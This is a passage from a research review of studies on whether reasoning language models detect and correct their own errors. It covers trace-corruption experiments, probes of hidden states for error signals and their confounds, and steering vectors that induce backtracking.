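| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. Their results support the first claim well but the second less so, because correct traces improved accuracy by only 9.6 points, and a loss of 3.2 points is a third of that. The losses are also hard to tell from noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and most of the loss from training on traces with wrong final answers comes from solving 9 of them instead of 12. Removing 20% of the keywords appeared to do slightly more harm than removing all of them, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little here.

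Training on traces with wrong final answers is also a weak test of whether expressions of doubt have to follow actual mistakes. A trace can contain four corrected mistakes and a fifth uncorrected one that makes the final answer wrong, and a model could still learn from it how corrections follow mistakes. Randomizing digits is a stronger test. If most of the digits in the pencil calculation were random, a reader couldn't tell that "wait" came after a wrong product, or that the second product was better. A model trained on traces altered this way still kept more than half of the gain.

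The model can hardly have learned from this data how to tell right arithmetic from wrong. Either it learned to imitate a routine of trying, doubting and trying again, which it carries out whether or not anything is wrong, or it could already recognise many errors and learned a routine that reuses this ability. Imitation and reuse can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. Learned monitoring is the least supported explanation, at least for large models trained on a few thousand traces.

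The evidence is clearer that copying expressions of doubt, such as "wait", doesn't explain the gains. A model trained on traces without these expressions improved almost as much as the others. A model trained on shuffled traces used more of them than one trained on intact traces, but was no more accurate than before training.

The model trained on shuffled traces also opened over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. A model can evidently learn to imitate doubt with no error to prompt it, if its training data presents doubt that way.

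Training on shuffled steps would damage any reasoning, though, with or without self-correction, so the harm is not evidence of monitoring. Shuffled steps refer to results that haven't appeared yet, and the model learned to do the same, referring to calculations it had never made. Sensitivity to order shows that the model learned how one step builds on another, which may or may not include checking.

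### Traces from the wrong problem

In maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, training on search traces improved accuracy even when the traces came from other mazes. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. A model trained on the routes alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Adding each maze's own search log to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding logs from other mazes instead raised it to 83.3%. In a second set of models, tested on an unfamiliar kind of maze, training with mismatched logs gave 95.4% accuracy, against 62.1% with matching logs.

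Reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the route, didn't restore the connection. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model trained on mismatched logs, but none of its correct solutions had a valid log. For one model trained on matching logs, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that steps from other problems ruined a trace. Consistency may explain part of the difference. As Valmeekam and colleagues increased the share of mismatched logs, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means. A log from another maze is still coherent, whereas Li and colleagues spliced together steps from many problems.

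The tasks also differ. A model that finds routes can learn to write a log and then ignore its contents. In a competition problem, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so a step that doesn't belong disrupts the steps after it. Valmeekam and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters, so training from scratch doesn't fully explain them.

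The maze results also affect how to interpret studies that train models on traces with corrections. To attribute an improvement to the corrections, researchers need a control model trained on traces that lack them but are otherwise the same.

### What reinforcement learning needs to start from

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) included such controls in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game. After training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

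Before this training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that this explained the gap between the models, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes appears in successful attempts. So they first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown traces by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained checking and backtracking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen.

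The control conditions removed the reasoning or replaced it with placeholder text of the same length. Llama stayed at around 30 to 35% in both, so extra tokens alone don't account for the improvement in this game. A second comparison used ordinary web pages about mathematics, which a language model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Further pre-training on pages that contained checking and backtracking brought Llama level with Qwen, but pages with little of either did not.

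Traces that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong solutions prepared Llama for reinforcement learning as well as correct traces did. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than the correctness of the answers. This fits imitation, since the model could be learning a pattern of activity. But a Countdown trace that ends in a wrong solution can still contain many correct checks. For example, rejecting 280 as too high for a target of 32 is correct even if the player never finds the solution. The reinforcement learning also rewarded only correct answers, so it could have removed checks that didn't help. To settle the matter, someone would have to prime a model with false checks, such as traces that reject a total of 32 when the target is 32.

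Qwen's behaviour later in training suggests that words are an even poorer guide to whether a model is checking its work. At first it wrote out the result of each check, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment and stopped when it reached the target. To stop there, it had to compare the total with the target in some way, so it was presumably still checking. Counting only phrases of doubt would have missed this.

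However, failures in Countdown are easy to detect, because the target and the total are both in the text and comparing them reveals every failure. A model can make this comparison without any information about its own reasoning. Training on the game can establish a useful habit of checking, but it remains an open question whether the habit would extend to errors that are harder to see.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

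Comparisons between reinforcement learning and distillation usually involve different models or data. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, kept both the same. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that already backtracks a lot. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on physics problems, and another to imitate correct solutions to the same problems from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had each version attempt each of 80 new problems 100 times, and counted phrases that retract something, such as "Let me recalculate", but not vaguer words like "Hmm".

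| Backtracks per attempt | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| All attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |

Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve, while imitation suppressed it on all problems. If so, reinforcement learning taught the model something about when backtracking is worthwhile, which would be a form of control that responds to the state of the reasoning.

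The numbers could have a more mundane explanation. After reinforcement learning, correct attempts were also longer, at 5,399 tokens instead of 3,594, and their backtracks per thousand tokens barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.8. Accuracy also rose from 39.4% to 54.1%, which changed the makeup of the two groups, as attempts at harder problems, with more backtracking, moved from the wrong group to the correct one. If the number of backtracks in each attempt had stayed the same, and the newly correct attempts had about 41 each, the averages would have been close to those in the table.

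That would require the new successes to come from attempts with even more backtracking than the average failure. This seems unlikely, so some of the shift is probably real. Comparing the same problems before and after training, at similar accuracy, would give a better answer, but it still would not show whether the model backtracked after actual mistakes.

After imitation training, the student's wrong attempts grew from 9,406 to 12,477 tokens but contained fewer backtracks, so the rate of backtracking fell by half, from 3.3 to 1.6 per thousand tokens. The student seems to have picked up the length and style of its teacher's writing, including how often the teacher retracts a step or how it phrases a retraction. Since backtracking changed so readily with the teacher's style, it probably doesn't depend only on the student's own errors.

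Yet the imitating model was more accurate on problems like those in its training, scoring 58.4% against 54.1% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. On problems adapted from research papers, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 25.0% and the imitating model scored 19.5%, barely above the original model's 19.1%. Reinforcement learning may have preserved a general ability to recover from errors, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Woodward and colleagues didn't test whether backtracking caused the difference in scores.

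### Backtracking without words

All of these models reason in text, so imitation of text could always explain the results. Latent reasoning models rule out that explanation, at least for the reasoning itself, because they pass their hidden state through the same layers repeatedly before they write anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a latent reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn can produce an answer after any number of passes, so they could see which answer it favoured after each of 30 passes.

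Cui and Ye tested Huginn on 260 questions with four possible answers. When the question is what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, no option leads at first, then "fish" leads, and then "echinoderm" does. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, and a different answer later did the same and was the final answer. Huginn backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest.

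The paper doesn't specify whether the 34% difference is relative or in percentage points. Backtracking ended on the right answer 52% of the time. A difference of 34 points would mean the other cases were right only 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options. A relative difference is more plausible and would put the other cases at about 39%.

In 72% of backtracks, the answer Huginn abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as with "fish". Huginn also seems to take longer over harder choices, since its preferences took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd.

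Huginn writes no words while this happens, so it can't be reproducing phrases of doubt. Something that looks like backtracking can therefore arise from repeated computation, without a written "wait". This weakens the claim that nothing inside a language model could correspond to changing its mind, although most reasoning models don't loop in this way and may work differently.

Cui and Ye's result is weaker evidence that Huginn notices its mistakes. They compared cases in which the model changed its answer with cases in which it didn't, and the two groups may involve different questions. They didn't prevent the changes to see whether accuracy would fall. Their breakdown of abandoned answers also lists only wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often the model abandons a right answer. The early passes may favour whatever resembles the question, and later passes may add information that outweighs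 the resemblance. The leading answer would then change in the way they observed, even if nothing in the model represented the first answer as an error.

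## Whether hidden states register errors that the text does not show

If a model internally represents an answer as wrong, its hidden states should differ after wrong and right answers, even when the text is equally confident. Several groups have trained probes to detect this difference and report AUROCs above 0.9. But wrong answers also tend to come with harder problems, longer texts and more unusual numbers, and a probe can learn to detect any of these instead of the error.

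### Training and testing an error probe

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, follow the usual procedure. A model solves 100 maths problems, and a program marks each solution right (0) or wrong (1) by its final answer. The researchers run each finished solution through the model again and save the hidden state h at the last token, at a number of layers. They rescale every number in h to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the solutions, and then fit a logistic regression:

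p(error | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that wrong solutions get probabilities near 1 and correct ones near 0, and it penalizes large weights.

The probe needs the penalty because it has far more weights than training examples. In Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models in this experiment, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers. With only 100 solutions, some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good fit on the training data is therefore not evidence that the hidden states register errors.

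Yuan and colleagues split the 100 solutions into five parts, train a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They keep the layer with the highest average AUROC. Since the best of many layers will score well partly by luck, they then test some of the probes on 200 new problems.

### Intermediate answers in long reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches several answers before it settles on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. They studied five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. They split each trace wherever a paragraph contained a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", and used another language model to find and grade the answer in each piece. They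 then trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each piece to predict whether that answer was correct.

For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of maths problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the MATH problem set scored 0.83 on easier school problems, slightly higher than a probe trained on those easier problems, but only 0.63 on the logic puzzles. A 32-billion-parameter model had the highest AUROC, above 0.9, on AIME problems, though that test had only 104 answers to 25 problems.

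Zhang and colleagues also found some signal before the model had written the answer. They mainly measured accuracy, which was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and peaked at 79%. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so labelling every answer "right" would have been nearly as accurate.

The probe was useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. When a program ended the reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer at least a 0.85 probability of being right, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, against 88.6% without the rule. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, against about 82.5% when the program stopped after a fixed number of answers at a similar length. Without early stopping, the model kept checking answers that the probe already rated as very likely right.

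Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on traces may have strengthened this signal, because a probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model without such training. They acknowledge that the signal's origin is unclear. The chat model had also written its own short solutions, while the distilled model had written long traces, which contain more evidence about the answer. If a trace reaches 408 by three different routes, for example, 408 is probably right, and a reader can see this in the text. A cleaner test would run the same traces through the base model from which DeepSeek made the distilled one.

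### Confident text and the 0.95 result

Yuan and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models detect their own errors while expressing confidence in them. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The average was 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones, and the ratings separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.67. The probe reached 0.95. That figure belongs to a single small model, however. These are the results for the five models tested on new problems:

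| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validation on 100 problems | AUROC, 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The drop from 0.918 to 0.724 for the smallest model shows that cross-validation with 100 examples is unreliable. Four more models have only cross-validated scores, including the highest, 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B. That model solved just 33% of the problems, fewer than the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the figure probably understates its ability. The paper reports a 512-token limit on the reasoning. If many of the 72B model's solutions hit that limit, they would count as wrong, and a probe on the last token could score very well by recognising unfinished text.

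In one example of what they call hidden awareness, the model is asked how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gives an error probability of 0.93.

The text expresses no doubt, but it does show the error. A reader can see that "260 × 30" is wrong after a question about a week, and the hidden states may reflect a similar reading. To show that the information isn't in the text, Yuan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the wording of the first step alone. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.79 for a probe on the hidden state at the same point. But the text classifier uses only word frequencies, so it cannot detect that a week doesn't have 30 days. They did not test a text classifier on whole solutions, where the 0.95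 was measured.

The first-step result is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on 89 solutions and its 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84. On the same solutions, the probe that read the whole text scored 0.80, not 0.95.

The last model in the table matters most here because it was trained directly on deliberation traces. Yuan and colleagues describe it as trained with reinforcement learning, but it is one of DeepSeek's distilled students, which were trained only to imitate R1's text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was trained on the distillation samples for two or three epochs. Its score of 0.852 would be good evidence of an error signal in such a model if the probe was actually detecting errors.

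### Difficulty mistaken for error

A probe can achieve a high AUROC just by recognising hard problems. If a model gets an easy problem right in nine of ten attempts and a hard one right in one of ten, a probe could score every attempt at the hard problem 1 and every attempt at the easy one 0, without using any information about the attempts themselves. Of the 100 possible pairs of a wrong attempt and a right one, the wrong attempt has the higher score in 81, the scores tie in 18 because both attempts are at the same problem, and the right attempt has the higher score in one. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90.

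Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this into a formula:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between problems)

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the score within problems is 0.5 and the score between problems is 81/82. When a study uses one attempt per problem, as Yuan and colleagues did for their main result, λ is zero. The AUROC then contains no comparison between a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem.

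The effect is large in practice. Bulut scored 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 according to whether R1's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score, which ignores both the solution and the question, reached an AUROC of 0.873. Hidden states contain information that could support a similar score. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that linear probes on reasoning models' hidden states explained 22% to 37% of the variation in the difficulty of programming problems, after adjusting for solution length.

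Bulut then tested the distilled 7-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues had used, with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. A probe that read the hidden states after four tokens predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, which is chance, and it stayed at chance up to token 512. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better, peaking at 0.556. Most of the within-problem signal came from three problems, and in two of these the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning.

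This undermines claims that a model registers from the start whether its reasoning will succeed. It doesn't rule out that the hidden states register an error once the model has made one, because in traces that run to thousands of tokens, the model has often made no error by token 4, or even by token 512. Bulut expects the same controls to shrink Zhang and colleagues' results, but hasn't tested this.

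To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues generated five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, using probes that read the whole solution. For four ordinary models, wrong attempts scored higher by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, based on 13 to 24 problems per model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, which are far below 0.95 but suggest that some signal remains. For the distilled reasoning model, wrong attempts scored 0.30 standard deviations lower. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems (14), which is plausible because the difference was far from statistically significant. But it leaves no evidence that the probe detects errors in the only model in their study that had trained on traces.

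In another experiment, they had a model attempt each problem 12 times and used the probe to pick the attempt least likely to be wrong. If the probe could tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem as well as its score of 0.95 implies, it should usually have picked a right attempt when there was one. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe's choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice, 75% for the most common answer and 88% for a perfect judge. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than random choice. These results are also what one would expect if the probe mostly measures the problem's difficulty, which is the same for all 12 attempts.

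### What a stronger text baseline leaves over

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, worked on a much larger scale, collecting 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models (4 and 8 billion parameters) on nearly 36,000 hard maths problems. Their text baseline used eleven features of the trace, including the number of sentences that check or retract something, sentence length and where the answer appears. It predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both.

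Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, depending on the model and the training method. With so many traces, this gain is clearly not due to chance, but it is small. The probe's lead over the text baseline was also below 0.05, the minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for saying that a probe uses information from hidden states.

The text baseline is strong partly because it counts the model's own expressions of doubt. If a model retracts steps more often when its reasoning is going wrong, the text already contains some of its error signal, and the hidden states have less to add. The small gain from adding hidden states is therefore evidence against the model knowing much more about its errors than the text reveals, but it doesn't show that the model lacks an error signal. The baseline's eleven features also don't include any check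 of the mathematics, which a competent reader would add.

Each problem appears in several traces, so assigning traces to training and testing at random can put the same problem in both, which is called leakage. A probe may then learn to recognise a particular problem and predict failure because the model usually fails it. In a deliberately leaky version of the experiment, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with some training trace. The AUROC barely moved, from about 0.81 to 0.82, but the gap between the probe's miss rates for two kinds of failure in the smaller model more than doubled, from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points. Leakage can therefore distort a finer result even when the overall score barely changes. Keeping whole problems out of training prevents leakage but doesn't remove the difficulty confound, since a probe can still detect that an unfamiliar problem is hard.

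The kinds of failure matter because only some wrong answers result from a particular bad step. To find such steps, Subhnil and colleagues cut each wrong trace at many points and had the model finish it 8 or 16 times from each point. In some traces, the model almost never reached the right answer, even from the beginning. In others, the "near misses", it could still reach the right answer from the end of its reasoning. The remaining traces had a fatal step, after which the model almost never recovered.

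The probe missed fatal steps more often than near misses, though a monitor should be especially good at catching fatal steps. For the larger model, it gave 81% of traces with a fatal step at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of near misses. About five in six of all traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe would seldom give a trace less than an even chance. The probe's estimate fell at the fatal step by 0.035 on average relative to the rest of the trace, but by only 0.005 relative to steps at a similar position in the same trace. Another probe, trained to find the fatal step in the smaller model's finished traces, came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through.

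These numbers probably understate what the hidden states contain. In about half of the traces, a technical fault caused the hidden state recorded for the last step to come from an earlier one, and the labels for fatal steps are noisy. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels are the bigger problem, because averaging several of their probes sometimes beat the rule. Still, a correctness probe can be accurate on average but poor at detecting the errors at issue. Ye and colleagues' detector, for example, was 99% accurate overall but much worse at recognising fresh mistakes.

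### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid noisy labels by inserting the errors themselves. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier results with a wrong one. The wrong results were off by one, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, or calculated with the wrong operation or percentage. Each corrupted problem is paired with an uncorrupted version, so difficulty can't explain a difference between them.

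For every model, the best probe distinguished corrupted from intact contexts with an AUROC of at least 0.985. Holding out whole problems from the probes' training changed the scores by at most 0.003. The probes also detected kinds of error that were missing from their training, always with an AUROC above 0.91. But the four models in ordinary mode never expressed any doubt in their answers.

This looks like the clearest case of a hidden error signal, but much of that signal may come from the surface of the text. When Goel and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens, a probe on layer 0 already scored about 0.91. Layer 0 only looks up a fixed vector for each token, so the probe reached that score from the digits and words in the text, without their order. Unusually large numbers and wrong units would be easy to spot this way. Off-by-one errors are a better test. Scores for unfamiliar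 errors of this kind ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, though adding one to a round total can also leave an odd-looking number.

The same probes were no better than chance at predicting whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues conclude that the models encode the corruption but don't use it. If a stronger signal helped a model recover, the signal should predict recovery.

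The comparison is weaker than it seems. An error counts as spoiling an answer if the model is wrong with the error and right without it. All other corrupted cases form the comparison group of supposed recoveries, including problems that the model fails with or without the error. In ordinary mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the intact problems, so most of the supposed recoveries are probably failures, and the comparison could easily miss a signal that did predict recovery.

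One of the models, Qwen3-4B, was also tested in its "thinking" mode. Its probe score hardly changed, and its accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. But it wrote an average of only 89.5 tokens, far too few for real deliberation, which suggests that something cut its reasoning short. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length.

Planted errors also raise the question of what a probe detects. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on tool-using tasks in which all the earlier steps were correct, then tested them on steps that came after a mistake. Some of these steps were consistent with the mistake and therefore wrong, while others contradicted and corrected it. Probes on hidden states scored at or below chance, tending to rate the consistent but wrong steps as more correct than the corrections.

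In the pencil example, such a probe would classify "340 + 78 = 418" as correct and "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 78" as an error. Kim and colleagues attribute this to hidden states mainly representing whether a step fits the preceding text. When the preceding text is correct, fitting it is nearly the same as being correct, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two. Probes on the model's attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones, scored well above chance, so the information needed to recognise a repair was available inside the model, though not where researchers usually look for it.

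### Controls for a probe result

Four controls would rule out most of these alternative explanations:

- **A strong text baseline.** A classifier that reads only the text, and ideally one able to check the mathematics, shows how much the hidden states add.
- **Held-out problems.** No problem in the test should appear in the training data.
- **Comparison within one problem.** Right and wrong attempts at the same problem have the same difficulty.
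- **The base model before trace training.** Running the same traces through it shows whether the signal was already there.

The studies differ in which of these they include:

| Study | Text baseline | Held-out problems | Within one problem | Base model before traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Yes | No | No, a chat model instead |
| Yuan and colleagues | Word frequencies, first step only | Yes | Yes, on 13 to 24 problems | No |
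| Bulut | Question only | Yes | Yes, on 22 problems | No |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Eleven features of the trace | Yes | No, a statistical adjustment | No |
| Goel and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes, by design | No |

The missing data in the last column are the most serious gap in understanding what training on traces does. This gap would be easy to fill for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, because its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is public and can process the same traces.

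### A readable signal may go unused

A probe that passed all these tests would still not show that the model monitors itself. A network computes the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to predict text. A probe is trained using an outside program's labels of which answers were wrong, and it can combine those numbers in a way that no part of the model does.

Subhnil and colleagues' usual probe on the larger model gave a trace with a fatal step a higher probability of being right than a near miss in 76% of pairs. Another probe, trained on the same layers with labels based partly on how often the model could still recover, did so in only 40% of pairs. The two probes rank the same kinds of failure in opposite orders, so at most one of the rankings can be the model's own assessment, and perhaps neither is. Nelson and Narens allow for monitoring that leads to no control, but the information must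 still reach a meta-level within the system. The only meta-level certain to exist in a probing experiment is the probe, which is outside the model.

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to get better answers, and none worked. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but not all of the experiments support this. Choosing among 12 attempts tests how accurately the probe rates each attempt, not whether the model uses the signal. Asking the model to revise its answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and having it revise only the wrong answers raised accuracy by just 1 point. Even a perfect error signal would therefore have failed this test, because these models were so bad at revising.

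Another experiment copied hidden states from a correct solution into the model as it wrote a new one. Mixing the copied states equally with the model's own reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 0%. This replaces far more than an error signal, since a hidden state also represents what the model has just written and what should come next. Removing only the error direction from the larger model's states raised its accuracy from 33% to 47%, but these percentages are consistent with a test on just 15 problems, in which case the model would have solved only two more.

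Steering comes closest to a real test. Yuan and colleagues changed each hidden state to

h′ = h − α (h·ŵ) ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. With α = 1, this removes everything the state has in that direction; with α = 8, it reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 points. (They fitted the direction to rescaled hidden states but apparently applied it to the original ones, so it may not be quite the direction that the probe reads.)

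But we have little reason to expect that removing an error signal would improve a model's answers. If the model uses the signal to notice mistakes, removing it should make the model check less and leave its mistakes uncorrected. A test should therefore measure whether removing the signal changes how often the model hesitates or backtracks. Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy, and mostly in models that express doubt in at most 1% of their solutions, so removing the signal could hardly have reduced their hesitation.

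## Whether the internal error signal causes backtracking

An error signal might make the model express doubt or go back, and this might then lead to a better answer. In the pencil example, the first effect exists if "wait" becomes less likely when researchers remove the signal after "17 × 4 is 78". The second exists if going back makes the model more likely to reach 408. The failed repairs that Yuan and colleagues reported concern only the second effect, since a model can notice a mistake and still not fix it.

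In one experiment, noticing an error had a large effect on whether a model revised its answer but hardly any on whether the revision was right. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, which it answered without written reasoning. The model then saw each of its answers again, judged whether it was right, and answered a second time. When it had flagged a wrong answer as wrong, it changed the answer 97% of the time, compared with 27% when it had missed the error. Its new answers were right only about a third of the time in both cases. Overall accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 79.2%, so final accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of the error judgment's effect.

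### A direction that produces "wait"

Researchers can easily make a reasoning model backtrack more or less. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding a backtracking vector to the hidden states of distilled R1 models made them backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. But that vector came from sentences in which the model was already backtracking, so it may have represented little more than that the model was about to write "wait".

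Ward and colleagues therefore looked for a cause further back. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran these traces through the reasoning model and, separately, through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. In each model they computed

v = (average hidden state shortly before backtracking) − (average hidden state at comparison points in all the traces)

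"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens earlier, which is usually the start of the preceding sentence. The hidden states came from layer 10 of 32, where steering worked best. Finally, they added multiples of v while each model wrote new text, and counted how many of its words were "wait" or "hmm".

The base model's vector worked about as well on the reasoning model as the reasoning model's own vector. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). Neither vector made the base model write "wait". The base model's states therefore differ before a backtrack, even though it is only reading another model's text, and training on traces made that difference affect what the model writes.

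Two kinds of control support this. First, Ward and colleagues checked whether the vector was only directly raising the score of words like "wait". They multiplied it by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores, and the resulting scores did not favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did favour these words, and were less effective. Second, they tried adding random noise to the hidden states, adding the average state, amplifying the existing state, and adding vectors from sentences that make deductions or set up the problem. All of these changes produced "wait" much less often than the backtracking vector did.

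The noise still had some effect, and the text stayed coherent. One possible reason is that noise damages the computation and the model detects the damage, which would be a kind of monitoring. Another is that this model tends to write "wait" when its hidden states are unusual. Ward and colleagues leave the question open. Either way, an increase in "wait" after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention acts on an error signal.

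They also could not establish what the direction represents. It is present throughout the model's text, including many places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Because it causes backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, they think it is only one of several cues. Calling it an error signal would require knowing whether it is stronger after wrong steps than after right ones, which they did not test.

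The null result in the base model is also limited because it comes from counting only "wait" and "hmm", the words a reasoning model uses to express doubt. A base model might respond to the same error signal by changing the subject or writing a less confident sentence, which the count would miss.

### Knowing how and knowing when

If base models already have the representations, reasoning training might mainly teach when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 automatically discovered categories, each corresponding to an operation such as checking an intermediate result. For each category, they trained a vector that steers the base model towards what the reasoning model would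 write next.

The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. When both models predicted the same next token, the base model output that token. When they disagreed, the program used the reasoning model's hidden state to select a category and added that category's vector to the base model's states. The reasoning model thus determined when the base model used skills it already had.

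How well this worked depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. The cleanest comparison involves three 32-billion-parameter models built from the same base, because the gap to be closed is nearly the same for each. These are their scores on a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
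| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three problem sets, steering closed about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use existing skills, while distillation teaches new ones. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, they reported closing up to 91% of the gap and concluded that reasoning models in general mostly learn when to use existing skills.

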